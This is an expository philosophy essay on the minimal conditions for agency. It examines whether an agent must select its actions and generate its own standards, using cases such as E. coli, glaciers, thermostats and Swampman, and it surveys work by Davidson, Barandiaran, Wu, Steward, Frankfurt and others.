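# Minimal conditions for agency: selecting actions and generating standards

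## Minimal agency and the two proposed conditions

In philosophy, agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has it. Adult humans are agents if anything is. Minimal agency is what separates the simplest agents from things that are not agents. The philosophers and theoretical biologists who study it ask what a system needs, at minimum, to act, and they do not assume that this includes intentions, language or the ability to reflect.

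A glacier moving down a valley and a bacterium swimming towards sugar both change their surroundings, the glacier much more so. Most people would still say that the bacterium, if either, is doing something, and that the glacier's movement just happens. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the glacier as an example of something that interacts with its environment without being an agent. He is more guarded about living organisms, which he calls candidates for agency.

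It is harder to say what the difference is. Defining it as being alive would rule out machine agents by definition, and would not explain why being alive matters. The way something moves is not enough to mark the difference either. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), describes the pursuit of a goal as movement that adjusts to obstacles, persists through setbacks and stops on arrival. Ice does something similar when it parts around an outcrop, closes up again below it and continues downhill until it reaches ground warm enough to melt it as fast as it arrives. Ferrero acknowledges that simple physical systems that drift towards an equilibrium can seem to persist as if they had an aim. He leaves open whether observable behaviour could ever rule them out or whether an agent needs some internal representation of its goal.

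Two other differences look more promising. First, the bacterium can swim in several directions, and its internal processes help determine which one it takes, whereas the slope and the weight of the ice determine the glacier's path. Second, the bacterium can do badly, for example by swimming into poison, but a glacier doesn't fail at anything when it melts.

### The belief-desire account of action

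Most philosophers of action begin with people. Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963 developed what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* calls the standard conception of action, which holds that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Suppose someone turns on a light and alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. Alerting the burglar is still something she does, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". On this view, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, and Davidson took a reason to be a desire for something together with a belief about how to get it.

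Davidson added that the desire-belief pair must cause the behaviour. Elisabeth Pacherie gives his argument in her 2025 entry on action in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A person may have several reasons for what she does but act on only one of them, and that one is *her* reason because it caused her behaviour. Davidson also pointed out that causation alone is not enough. In his example, a climber intends to rid himself of the man hanging on his rope, and the intention so unnerves him that his grip loosens. The right mental state has caused the right movement, but the movement is not an action. The causation must therefore run "in the right way", and philosophers still disagree about what that way is. Many later versions of the theory replace the desire-belief pair with an intention that starts the movement and continues to guide it.

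It would be strange to credit the bacterium with a desire for sugar and a belief about where the sugar is. Davidson went much further in 1982, arguing that only creatures with language have such attitudes, which rules out dogs as well as bacteria. Other philosophers ascribe beliefs and desires to animals wherever this best explains what the animals do, but it can be hard to tell when it does. Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, which need not represent anything, sometimes explains an animal's behaviour as well as a desire would. Pacherie's examples are a cat pouncing on a mouse, a bird building a nest, a zebra grazing and an infant reaching for a toy. All of them clearly behave purposefully, but it is doubtful that any of them acts intentionally if that requires reasons, justification and practical reasoning.

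Under this account, it is also hard to tell whether a machine is an agent, because we must first decide whether it has beliefs and desires, which is at least as hard. Daniel Dennett holds that it is proper to ascribe beliefs and desires to a thing whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well, and his view presents no obvious obstacle to artificial agents. Realists about the mind reply that the thing must have the right internal states with the right contents, but they disagree about what gives a state its content.

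None of this refutes Davidson. One can read him as describing intentional agency, a particularly important kind, and accept that simpler kinds exist. But then his theory doesn't explain the simpler kinds. In *Agency*, a short survey of the field, Pacherie (2026) argues that those who start from intentional human action find it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler. She therefore begins with the classical approach and its limits, then considers what minimal conditions simpler forms of behaviour must meet to be genuine agency, before turning to conscious agency and to people acting together.

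The opposite mistake is to define agency so loosely that it covers everything. Ferrero observes that if agency is the power to make things happen, then the sun is an agent when it causes sunburn, and so is vinegar when it curdles milk. Requiring the power to come from inside helps only a little. In *Concepts of Agency*, Moss (2024) describes how the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha places concepts of agency between two extremes. At the minimal extreme, any source of action with an internal motive force counts as an agent, which would include a wind-up toy while its spring is unwinding. Minimal agency in the sense that matters here must require more than an internal motive force but less than belief.

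### Two conditions and three claims about them

Two proposals about minimal agency recur. According to the selection condition, an agent must itself select what it does from among the things it could do. This differs from natural selection, which works on populations over generations and which no organism performs. According to the own-standards condition, standards that the agent itself generates must govern its behaviour.

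A standard, or norm, is a non-arbitrary measure by which behaviour succeeds or fails, or goes better or worse. It need not be moral, and nobody need be aware of it. The own-standards condition requires that the system itself generate the standard. A clock that loses ten minutes a day is bad only by the standard of people who want to know the time. This is a derived standard, which applies to a system only because a designer, user or observer set it.

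Writers who invoke these conditions may be making any of three claims, and support for one of them is not support for the others.

- Each condition is necessary: nothing that lacks it is an agent. A single agent without it would refute the claim.
- Neither condition is sufficient alone: something could meet it and still not be an agent. Here a single good example establishes the claim. Butlin offers the heart, which can beat well or badly by the measure of its biological function and is no agent. This shows that being subject to standards is not enough. Whether those standards are the heart's *own* is a further matter.
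- Both conditions together are sufficient: whatever meets them is an agent, and nothing else is needed. This is the hardest of the claims to defend, because it has to hold for systems that nobody has thought of yet.

The claims bear on one another. If both conditions are necessary, and something could select actions without having standards of its own, then selecting is not sufficient for agency. But a philosopher who thinks that nothing really selects unless it has standards to select by will consider selection sufficient, because anything that selects would also have the standards. It therefore matters whether something can meet one condition without the other. Each condition can be met or not, which gives four combinations.

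| | Has standards of its own | Has no standards of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Selects what it does | A person choosing a way home | ? (perhaps a game-playing program) |
| Does not select what it does | ? (perhaps a bare protocell) | A glacier |

The program selects its moves, but the rules of the game and its designers determine what counts as winning. The protocell is a network of chemical reactions that builds and repairs itself inside a membrane but cannot change how it interacts with its surroundings. Both descriptions can be disputed. One could deny that the program selects anything, or argue that its goals are no longer only its designers'. One could also deny that a standard of success applies to a chemical system that cannot respond to it. The table omits the bacterium because its place is disputed too. Many theorists of minimal agency group it with the person, but a follower of Davidson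 would not.

### The three conditions of 2009

A well-known set of three conditions preceded these two. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) reviewed the definitions then current in robotics and artificial intelligence and found that most relied on terms as unclear as "agent" itself. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, for instance, defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which leaves "acting" unexplained. The definitions shared the idea of a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. Barandiaran and colleagues drew their three conditions from this idea. Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. Interactional asymmetry means that it modulates its exchanges with the environment in a way that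 the environment typically does not. Normativity means that it regulates those exchanges by its own norms.

Individuality is a precondition, because the other two features have to belong to something. Only the walls of its container mark where a gas ends, so it makes little sense to ask what the gas does by itself. Barandiaran and colleagues also require that a system's unity not depend on an observer. A table, a lamp and a computer form one "workplace" only because an observer groups them, whereas a cell maintains its own boundary by building and repairing its membrane.

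They argue by regress that every agent must draw its own boundary. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, also being an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows only that some agents must draw their own boundaries, since that is enough to stop the regress. A robot's boundary, for example, might be drawn by a person who draws her own.

Interactional asymmetry corresponds to the selection condition and normativity to the own-standards condition, though neither match is exact. The selection condition is stricter than interactional asymmetry, as the tremors of Parkinson's disease show. Barandiaran and colleagues count the patient as the active source of her tremor, so the tremor has interactional asymmetry, but she does not select it from among things she could do.

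The second gap is that they apply a stricter test of normativity to the tremor than to another of their cases, a kitten being warmed by its mother. They deny that the tremor is normative because the movements do not respond to any norm that the body generates. The patient's body has plenty of norms, but they are not connected to the shaking. The kitten does not regulate its own warming either, since its mother does that, yet they count normativity as present because the outcome suits a norm: the warmth keeps the kitten's temperature within the range it needs.

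The own-standards condition is best read as requiring only that the system generate standards by which its behaviour counts as going well or badly. The linking requirement is stronger, because it requires that these standards guide what the system selects. Anyone who holds that selection and own standards together suffice for agency has to say whether meeting those two conditions guarantees the link or whether the link is a further condition.

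Barandiaran and colleagues claim that each of their three conditions is necessary, that no one or two of them suffice, and that all three together do. The tremor and the kitten support the second claim, but only for single episodes, since kittens and patients are agents in much else that they do. Showing that a whole system could have one feature and never the other would take a different sort of example. For sufficiency, they say they find it very difficult to conceive of something that meets all three conditions and is not an agent. This is modest evidence, since there may be a counterexample that no one has thought of. They present the definition as a proposal that they might have to revise in light of experiments and models.

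The three conditions set out by Barandiaran and colleagues have nonetheless remained in use. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium that the Canadian research consortium IVADO held in May 2026, where Barandiaran and the cognitive scientist Clémence Bergerot judged artificial systems by versions of these conditions. Bergerot concluded that agency comes in degrees, and several others agreed. This conflicts only mildly with treating the conditions as necessary and sufficient, which seems to require a yes or no answer. A condition can set the minimum for an agent while leaving room for more, and Barandiaran and colleagues had already allowed that normativity can be stronger or weaker.

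### Consciousness, free will and responsibility

A minimal agent need not be answerable for what it does. Ferrero's example is a dog that chases you. The dog is acting, and it may well have reasons, but it does not know them as reasons. So nobody could ask it for a justification, and it would be out of place to hold it to account, whereas a human who chased you would owe you an explanation.

Free will is also a separate question. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their own desires move them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats free and self-controlled agency as refinements of ordinary agency. The own-standards condition does not presuppose free will, because an agent can generate a standard without choosing it, as a bacterium does with its need for sugar.

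Neither condition refers to conscious experience, so a theorist can accept both as necessary without taking a view on whether bacteria feel. But someone who believes that agency requires experience must deny that the two conditions are sufficient. At the IVADO symposium, the computer scientist Tegan Maharaj held that the forms of agency that matter for governance and safety do not require consciousness, while other participants doubted that functional similarity is enough to justify the word "agency" at all.

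Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed at the same meeting that people specify which kind of agency they mean instead of asking whether something is "really" an agent. As Facal summarises his scheme, minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to revise these in response to reasons. Sebo ties moral status and responsibility more closely to the intentional and rational kinds, so on his scheme a biologist can call a bacterium an agent without implying that it has moral status or is responsible for what it does.

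## Selecting an action: what it takes and what does the selecting

People use the word "select" for very different things. A machine that sorts coins by size selects them in some sense, and so does a diner who reads a menu and orders the soup. The claim that an agent must select what it does could therefore mean very little or a great deal. Four grades of selection are worth separating, from the weakest to the strongest:

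- Response: the system behaves differently when its inputs differ.
- Modulation: the system changes how it and its environment affect each other.
- Repertoire: the system could do more than one thing with the same input, and its internal state makes the difference.
- Two-way power: when the system does something, it could at that very moment have refrained.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good test case for them because biologists understand its swimming well. It swims in fairly straight runs, and every so often it tumbles on the spot and sets off in a random new direction. It cannot steer, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so on average it drifts towards the food.

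### Responding and modulating

*E. coli* responds to its surroundings, but so does almost everything else, including things that don't select actions. For example, litmus paper turns red in acid and blue in alkali, and a glacier speeds up on a steeper slope.

Defining action as response also leaves out behaviour that starts inside the animal. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, point to central pattern generators, groups of neurons that spontaneously produce the rhythms of walking, swimming and flying. They also cite brain-imaging research in which task-specific activity was only 1–2% of the background activity in the relevant areas. In their view, external stimuli mostly adjust activity already under way.

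Modulation is closer to selection. Barandiaran and colleagues made modulation central to interactional asymmetry after rejecting two simpler accounts of what makes a system the source of its own behaviour.

Several theorists, including the biologist Stuart Kauffman, hold that an agent gathers energy and channels it into work that sustains the agent. This definition distinguishes a cell that pumps ions out through its membrane from one that bursts because water has flooded in. But it does not fit a bird gliding to a target. The gliding is something the bird does, even though the wind supplies most of the energy and the bird controls its flight with slight movements of its wings.

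Statistical measurements can miss the difference between an action and something that merely happens to a system. One could measure how well changes inside a system predict later changes around it, and count the system as the source when its own changes come first. Barandiaran and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people going over a cliff, one diving into the sea and the other falling. The dive is an action and the fall isn't, but gravity and the air dominate both descents except for a split second at the start. The measurements would therefore hardly differ unless someone could collect a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls.

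Ferrero, in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, makes a similar point about coasting. An agent can let events take their course as long as they are going her way, provided she monitors them and is ready to intervene.

The bird and the diver each make a small change that alters how everything else acts on them. Barandiaran and colleagues express this in three equations:

- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
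- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q stands for the conditions under which the two interact, including constraints inside each of them. The rates of change dS/dt and dE/dt both depend on both states, so swapping the labels "system" and "environment" would leave the form of the equations unchanged. The equation for Δp breaks this symmetry. During some interval T, the state of the system changes p, which stands for some of the conditions in Q, and no equation has the environment change p in the same way.

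Before the dive, the diver's body interacts with solid ground. Her leg muscles contract, which is a change in S, and this removes the ground from the interaction, which is a change in p. From then on she is in free fall, and the two symmetrical equations describe what happens. If she had stood well back from the edge, the same contraction would have produced only a hop, so the effect also depends on the rest of Q.

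The definition requires the system to be capable of only some modulations at some times. In the extreme case, being able to break off an interaction is enough. The environment may occasionally change the conditions too, so Barandiaran and colleagues say only that it "typically" does not.

A mathematician might object that one could restore the symmetry by treating p as another variable and writing an equation for it. They answer that this fails for some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, because no one can integrate them into the description of the system's state. That may be right about the cliff edge, but they do not show that it holds for every agent.

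*E. coli* modulates, since each run or tumble changes what it encounters next. A thermostat arguably modulates too. When its metal strip bends far enough, it closes a switch and the heater warms the room. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that a thermostat is not an agent because it does not produce its own boundary, but that reason concerns individuality and leaves open whether the thermostat selects. They accept that the Parkinson's tremor also meets the condition for modulation. The third equation does not require that the system could have made a different change.

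### Many inputs, many outputs

Someone at a table sees a glass and a book. She could pick up either one or push either one away, so there are four possible paths from something she perceives to something she does. She will normally take only one. In *Movements of the Mind. Post 1*, a summary of the opening of his book on action and attention, Wayne Wu calls this a Selection Problem. The example shows its most familiar form, the Many-Many Problem, with several inputs and several possible outputs for each.

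Wu uses the word "bias" for any internal factor that explains why the agent took one path rather than another. Intentions are biases, but many other kinds exist, and a lot of them work automatically. Unlike Davidson, Wu regards an intention as a part of the action that shapes it from within, not as an earlier event that causes it.

In a pure reflex, by contrast, one input leads to one output, so there is nothing to select. Wu argues from this contrast that every action solves a Selection Problem. He also offers a weaker claim, that most of the actions philosophers care about do. Carolyn Dicey Jennings and Bence Nanay responded in 2016 with what they took to be actions that involve no such problem. In *Action always involves attention* (2019), Wu replied that they had misunderstood what a pure reflex is.

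The argument from reflexes has a gap. Even if a reflex has no alternatives and is not an action, it doesn't follow that the lack of alternatives is why it is not an action. A knee jerk might fail to be an action because a short loop through the spinal cord produces it without any influence from the rest of the person. But if the rest of her did influence it, the same tap on the knee could have had a different result, depending on her state. So someone who prefers this explanation still ends up requiring a repertoire.

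*Problems for Selection Problems* (2024), a commentary on Wu's book, raises a harder objection. It reads Wu as requiring a choice among several causally possible alternatives, and replies that some intentional actions are causally necessitated. A mother who sees her child step in front of a car may be unable to do anything except run, but she still runs intentionally.

Whether this example refutes Wu's claim depends on what "possible" means. If it means possible given everything about her at that moment, she had no alternative and the claim is false. If it means only that she can also stand still or shout, and that her fear for the child explains why she ran, the example doesn't count against the claim. The repertoire grade needs only this weaker sense, in which a system could have behaved differently with the same input if its internal state had been different.

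An ordinary thermostat fails this test, because a cold room always switches it on. *E. coli* appears to pass. Potter and Mitchell report that the cell's metabolic state changes how it responds to the same chemical stimulus, and that the cell combines information about acidity, temperature and the concentration of dissolved substances. Wu describes the inputs as psychological states, so he need not agree that a bacterium solves a Selection Problem, but the structure he describes does not require psychological inputs.

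### The power to refrain

In *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Helen Steward reserves the word "agent" for things with two-way powers, the power to do something or not to do it. She therefore requires more than a repertoire. In her view, human beings have two-way powers, but plants and inanimate objects do not.

She calls using such a power "settling". Until a person raises an arm, it is unsettled whether the arm will go up, and the person settles it by raising the arm. As a review in Philosophy Now explains, Steward thinks defenders of free will have paid too much attention to deciding and choosing. An animal can settle what happens just by moving its body, so even insects and spiders can do it.

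Steward concludes that agency and determinism are incompatible. If the distant past and the laws of nature had already fixed that a person's arm would go up, the person would have nothing left to settle. She argues that the future is not open if determinism is true, but that it must be open if some animals move themselves. Since some animals do move themselves, she concludes that determinism is false.

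According to Clarke's *Agency and Incompatibilism*, Steward's view covers absent-minded scratching as well as decisions, and cows and spiders (perhaps earthworms too) as well as people. On this view, none of them could exist as agents in a deterministic world, and everything they do must be undetermined from start to finish. Laws that fixed exact odds for each outcome would not satisfy Steward either. She holds that the laws limit what an agent can do without fixing how likely the agent is to do it.

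The second premise is the crux of Steward's argument. Everyone agrees that a cow walks across a field under its own power. A determinist will say this means only that the cow's own state produces the walking, which can be true whether or not the future is open. Steward needs "moves itself" to mean more than that, but it is less obvious that any animal moves itself in this stronger sense.

Oddly, Steward's view also implies that a spider in a deterministic universe is not an agent, even if no biologist could measure any difference between it and a spider in a universe with an open future. She could insist that the first one only looks like a spider, but it's hard to see why anyone studying spiders should accept that.

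Openness might not help an agent even where it exists. In a 2025 paper, Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell defend free will in an indeterministic universe. In response, *The Disutility of Indeterminism* grants that evolved agents have robust causal powers, but argues that indeterminism cannot make their use of those powers any more up to them. For example, the direction in which *E. coli* sets off after a tumble is random, and that is the part of its swimming it does not control.

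In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) replies with a model of deliberate decisions in which the agent has more than one physically open option and enough control to choose between them. He concludes that such choices are neither predetermined nor lucky. If he is right, openness is compatible with control, but showing that control requires openness would take a further argument. An argument about deliberation also would not obviously apply to a spider, let alone a bacterium.

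A well-known argument against two-way powers, based on a 1969 example by Harry Frankfurt, is weaker than it looks. In the example, a man decides to do something and does it, unaware that somebody will force him if he wavers. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, since nobody interfered. Ezio Di Nucci argues that this example conflicts with Frankfurt's 1978 account of action, which says that a movement is an action only if the agent guides it. If the other person had forced the movement, the man would not have been guiding it, so it would not have been his action. So he did have an alternative, which was not to act. Anyone who accepts Frankfurt's account of action should not use his example against Steward.

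### Guidance and the spider

Whichever grade one adopts, the selecting has to be the system's own. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent should drive itself as a whole, rather than be driven by an isolated module inside it. Their equations do not capture this requirement, because S is the state of the entire system. A change in p therefore counts as the system's doing even if one small part of S caused it.

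Davidson looked for the difference between an action and a mere movement in what happened beforehand, while Frankfurt, in his account of guidance, looked at what happens during the movement. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* describes Frankfurt's question as whether the agent is in control of her movements, whatever caused them. In Davidson's example, a climber's grip loosens because his own desire and belief unnerve him. On Frankfurt's account, letting go is not the climber's action because he isn't in control of his hand, and we can conclude this without working out which causes run "in the right way".

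Guidance does not require constant effort. Frankfurt's example is a driver coasting downhill who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. She may do nothing for minutes, but she is still guiding the car because she is ready to brake or steer if needed.

Guidance does not require human thought either. Frankfurt compares a walking spider with one whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the walking spider is moving its legs itself. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, quotes the key step, which is that the contrast in the spider and the contrast in human beings "are the same". If so, a theory that explains action through beliefs, desires or intentions wrongly treats a feature of human action as a feature of all action. Davidson's defenders might deny that the contrasts are the same, and say that a spider's walking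 resembles action in being self-controlled but lacks what makes human behaviour action.

The boy and his strings are outside the spider. Control by an internal mechanism is a harder case. When the light fades, a mechanism in a person's body widens her pupils to suit the light. Frankfurt denies that she widens them because, he says, the guidance belongs to a mechanism with which she cannot be identified. Tyler Burge also ties the simplest agency to what the whole organism does.

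But Frankfurt does not explain what it takes for a creature to be identified with a mechanism. Nerve cells and muscles control the spider's legs, and he needs to say why this counts as the spider guiding its movements when the operation of the mechanism that controls a person's pupils does not count as the person guiding hers. Without an answer, "the agent guides the movement" nearly restates "the movement is an action". *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, examines later theories that apply guidance to automatic and habitual actions. It finds the existing versions problematic and recommends Anscombe's approach instead.

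Wu faces the same difficulty. In his theory, attention selects a path through the Many-Many Problem. Aaron Henry, in *Attention as Selection for Action*, asks whether attending is an action or a reflex. If it is an action, it must solve a selection problem of its own, which takes another act of attention, and so on without end. If it is a reflex, the agent contributes nothing to the selection. Henry thinks Wu's account can be developed to avoid this dilemma. One natural way out is to deny that the agent must perform a separate act of selecting. The agent's overall state might do the selecting, as its parts influence one another and settle on one course.

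### When the whole organism is the cause

Potter and Mitchell defend a version of this. They want to show that an organism can be the cause of its behaviour, against three rival claims: that the environment determines the behaviour, that some part of the organism does, and that all causing happens among the smallest particles. They propose eight criteria:

- thermodynamic autonomy, which means staying out of equilibrium with the surroundings behind a physical boundary
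- persistence through time
- endogenous activity, which starts on the inside
- holistic integration, which means that the parts constantly affect one another
- low-level indeterminacy, which means that the present physical state does not fix the next one
- multiple realisability, which means that many microscopic arrangements can amount to the same larger pattern
- historicity, which means that evolution and learning have shaped what signals mean to the system
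- agent-level normativity, which means that things go well or badly for the whole system

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and they say that living things are not necessarily the only things that could meet them all.

Integration bears most directly on what does the selecting. Textbooks describe the swimming of *E. coli* as a chain in which a receptor detects food, a series of chemical signals relays the detection, and a flagellum moves the cell. On that description, the chain causes the swimming and the bacterium is just its location. Potter and Mitchell reply that the chain looks self-contained only because experimenters hold the rest of the cell constant. In ordinary conditions, the cell's metabolic state keeps altering what the chain does. Other pathways also interact, and signals involved in heat shock, for example, can affect respiration. So no single part is a good answer to the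 question of which part made the bacterium tumble.

This is good evidence against the view that the chain does the selecting, but weaker evidence that the whole is a cause over and above its parts. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that integration cannot explain any causal power beyond that of the interacting parts. The parts of a thunderstorm also interact so closely that nobody can say which of them caused the lightning, but it does not follow that the storm selected where to strike. Potter and Mitchell never claimed that integration is enough without the other seven criteria. But two of those, historicity and agent-level normativity, concern standards, so standards may be much of what makes the selecting the organism's own.

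Potter and Mitchell also argue from the way neurons work. A neuron typically fires if enough signals reach it within a short period, and the exact timing of each signal usually makes no difference. Many microscopic arrangements therefore have the same effect, and replacing one with another can change the outcome only if it also changes the larger pattern. This is a persuasive reason for looking above the level of particles, but it would be just as persuasive if physics were deterministic, so this argument at least does not need the low-level indeterminacy that they call necessary.

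A follower of Davidson might accept all of this and still say that beliefs and desires cause actions, leaving nothing for the agent to do. Potter and Mitchell answer that only an agent can have a belief, and that the full set of an agent's states, integrated and shaped by its history, "just is agent causation". This comes close to agreeing with the opponent, because if an agent causes an action by virtue of its states causing it, the two sides differ mostly over which description to prefer. The difference hardly matters for a minimal account, since the selecting is the system's own on either description.

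### A formal model of self-determination

Ohmura and colleagues rank agency in four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent determinism", in which the agent itself initiates its acts. They want more than a change of description, and they try to model the highest level.

It starts from supervenience. A property supervenes on a lower level if it cannot change unless something at the lower level changes, as the temperature of a gas cannot change unless its molecules move differently. Ohmura and colleagues first show why this gives the higher level nothing to do. Let x be the lower-level state and X = b(x) the property that it fixes. Suppose that a law says how x changes and mentions X. Leaving aside other variables:

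x_(t+1) = p(x_t, X_t) = p(x_t, b(x_t)) = p′(x_t)

One can always replace X with b(x) to get a law about x alone, so X accompanies what happens without affecting it.

Their solution is to add something that x does not fix. Suppose a system contains two neural networks, whose lower-level states x and y determine which functions, X and Y, the networks compute. The system also holds a list of symbols that specifies an equation for X and Y to satisfy. It might be XY = YX, which says that applying the functions in either order gives the same result. The difference between the two sides is an error, and feedback at the lower level adjusts x and y until the error disappears. The list, c, changes according to a law of its own, in which w stands for further variables outside the lower level:

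c_(T+1), w_(T+1) = P(c_T, w_T)

When P alters the list, the networks have a new equation to satisfy, a new error appears, and the system starts moving again. Ohmura and colleagues identify P with the "I" that initiates an act. They say this arrangement also yields interactional asymmetry, because the higher level sets the equation and the lower level can only work to satisfy it.

How independent the list is depends on how one divides the levels. Any real device has to store the list physically, perhaps as charges on a chip or activity in neurons. If those physical states count as part of the lower level, the substitution that made X idle makes the list idle too. Ohmura and colleagues accept that their system obeys physics throughout, and claim only that the laws of one level do not determine what the system does.

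But a programmable thermostat comes close to meeting that description. Its clock changes the target temperature regardless of how warm the room is, the new target creates an error, and the heater runs until the error is gone. The thermostat falls short because Ohmura and colleagues require the target to be a relation between functions, not a fixed quantity such as 20 degrees. They reason that fixed quantities presuppose a scale of measurement, which a system cannot set for itself. But this difference seems unlikely to be what separates a timer from an "I".

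The equations are also in tension with their explanation. The "I" is supposed to change the list in light of experience, but in the equations P takes only c and w as inputs, and neither comes from the body or the environment. Either w carries information about experience, in which case the higher level depends on the lower one after all, or the "I" changes its goals regardless of what happens.

Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear how a system could determine *meaningful* goals internally, and that nobody knows how to intervene on the list in a real brain, which makes the model hard to test there. They also place the model at one extreme of the range of agency, so even a successful version would not show what the simplest agents need.

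### The grade that minimal agency needs

A minimal account should require a repertoire. If modulation were enough, the tremor would count as agency, and requiring a two-way power in Steward's sense would make every claim about animal agency depend on an unsettled question in physics. A repertoire already gives a modest version of the power to refrain, since a bacterium that runs would have tumbled if its state had been different enough.

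The account also needs a way to tell whether a repertoire belongs to the whole system or to one of its parts. Integration gives a workable test, which is to hold the input fixed and vary the state of the rest of the system. The system does the selecting if its response changes and the change depends on many parts acting together, but if one part determines the response regardless of the others, that part does the selecting. *E. coli* does fairly well on this test and the widening pupil does badly, though there will be no sharp line between them.

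The tremor poses some difficulty for this proposal, because a patient's general state affects it too. Stress, for example, can make it worse. One can reply that stress changes only how strongly she shakes, whereas running and tumbling are different behaviours. That reply seems right, but it requires a way to tell when behaviours are different. The most natural way is to ask what difference they make *to the organism*, and that already brings in standards.

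A programmable thermostat also has a small repertoire, since at the same low room temperature it turns the heating on by day and leaves it off at night. It fails the test of integration because the clock alone determines which it does, but an engineer could build a machine in which many interacting parts determined the response. A minimal account can accept that such a machine selects actions, because selecting is only one of the account's two conditions for agency.

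## Standards of a system's own: where they could come from

The second condition for agency is that an agent's standards come from the agent itself. Philosophers have proposed several ways this could happen, but they do not all mean the same thing when they call a standard a system's "own".

### Three meanings of "own"

Suppose a faulty boiler fills a bedroom with carbon monoxide while someone is asleep. The gas takes the place of oxygen in her blood, so her breathing is going badly by a standard that comes from her own body's need for oxygen. She does not respond to this standard, because the gas has no smell and her body does not detect it in time to wake her, but the standard is still her own.

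The reverse is true of a clock that adjusts itself to a radio time signal. It corrects itself whenever it drifts, but people decided what counts as the right time. The two cases show that we should separate three relations:

- A standard *applies* to a system if the system's behaviour can meet it or fall short of it.
- A system *generates* a standard if the standard applies because of what the system itself is or does.
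- A system is *sensitive* to a standard if it behaves differently depending on how well it is meeting it.

Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, similarly distinguish between establishing a norm and following one. They take the distinction from the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem and simulate a simple cell that does both. Adaptivity, the capacity to detect and correct a drift towards one's own breakdown before the breakdown happens, is a kind of sensitivity.

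The own-standards condition is about generating, since standards apply even to an ordinary clock. Sensitivity matters more for the linking requirement.

### Standards from evolutionary history

A heart that pumps weakly is a bad heart, whether or not anyone has decided that it is. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright accounted for such judgements by defining a thing's function as the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump blood. But a particular heart's pumping cannot explain how that heart came to exist, since it had to exist before it could pump.

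Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others avoided this problem by appealing to ancestors. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno 2009) describes the resulting theory, on which a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favour earlier instances of the trait. Philosophers call this a selected-effects function. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, the animals that had them left more offspring, and the offspring inherited hearts. Hearts also make a noise, but natural selection did not favour them for it, so a quiet heart that pumps well is not failing at anything. Because the function depends on ancestors, a heart deformed since birth still has the function of pumping. This is a strength of the theory, because it explains how an organ can fall short of a standard it has never met.

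The best-known objection to the selected-effects theory concerns a creature with no ancestors. Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and producing, by coincidence, an exact physical copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, has a heart that pumps, but natural selection did not produce it. On the selected-effects theory, his heart therefore has no function and cannot malfunction.

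Millikan accepts that an accidental double has no functions, even if it matches the original molecule for molecule. Christensen and Bickhard, who point this out in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, object that it makes functions epiphenomenal, meaning that whether something has a function makes no difference to what it does. Swampman and Davidson would digest, bleed and heal in the same way, although on Millikan's account only Davidson's organs would have the function of doing so.

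A defender can reply that the theory is about the actual living world, which contains no swampmen. Chemists who say that water is H₂O do not withdraw the claim when someone imagines a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. According to Mossio and colleagues, defenders also argue that only history can separate what a trait is for from benefits it happens to bring.

This reply works better for biology than for agency. A biologist who wants to know why hearts exist has good reason to study ancestors. But a swamp bacterium, which has no ancestors, would swim towards sugar and starve without it just as an ordinary bacterium does, and it would be odd to say that only the ordinary one could do well or badly.

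Christensen and Bickhard also object that the theory assumes what it should explain. They argue that natural selection can favour a new trait only if the trait is already useful, and that calling it useful means calling it good in some way. This objection is weaker, because "useful" need only mean that the trait's bearers leave more offspring. That is a fact about numbers, and the standard can come afterwards.

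Even if the theory survives both objections, it does not supply a standard that the organism generates. A newborn gazelle's legs are for running because of what happened to other gazelles long ago. The gazelle did not produce this standard, though the standard isn't derived either, since nobody designed the legs. Barandiaran and Egbert describe the rival, organisational approach as reversing the order of explanation, so that natural selection favoured the trait because it already served a function in the organisation of a living system.

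### Norms that hold whether or not anyone sets them

The gazelle may count as an agent even though it did not produce its standards. In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) proposed a simple kind of agency that requires standards to apply to an agent but does not require the agent to generate them. His 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*, as quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines this agency as functioning, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central behavioural capacities and not purely from subsystems. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, reports that Burge thinks this kind of agency probably extends to single-celled organisms such as paramecia and amoebae.

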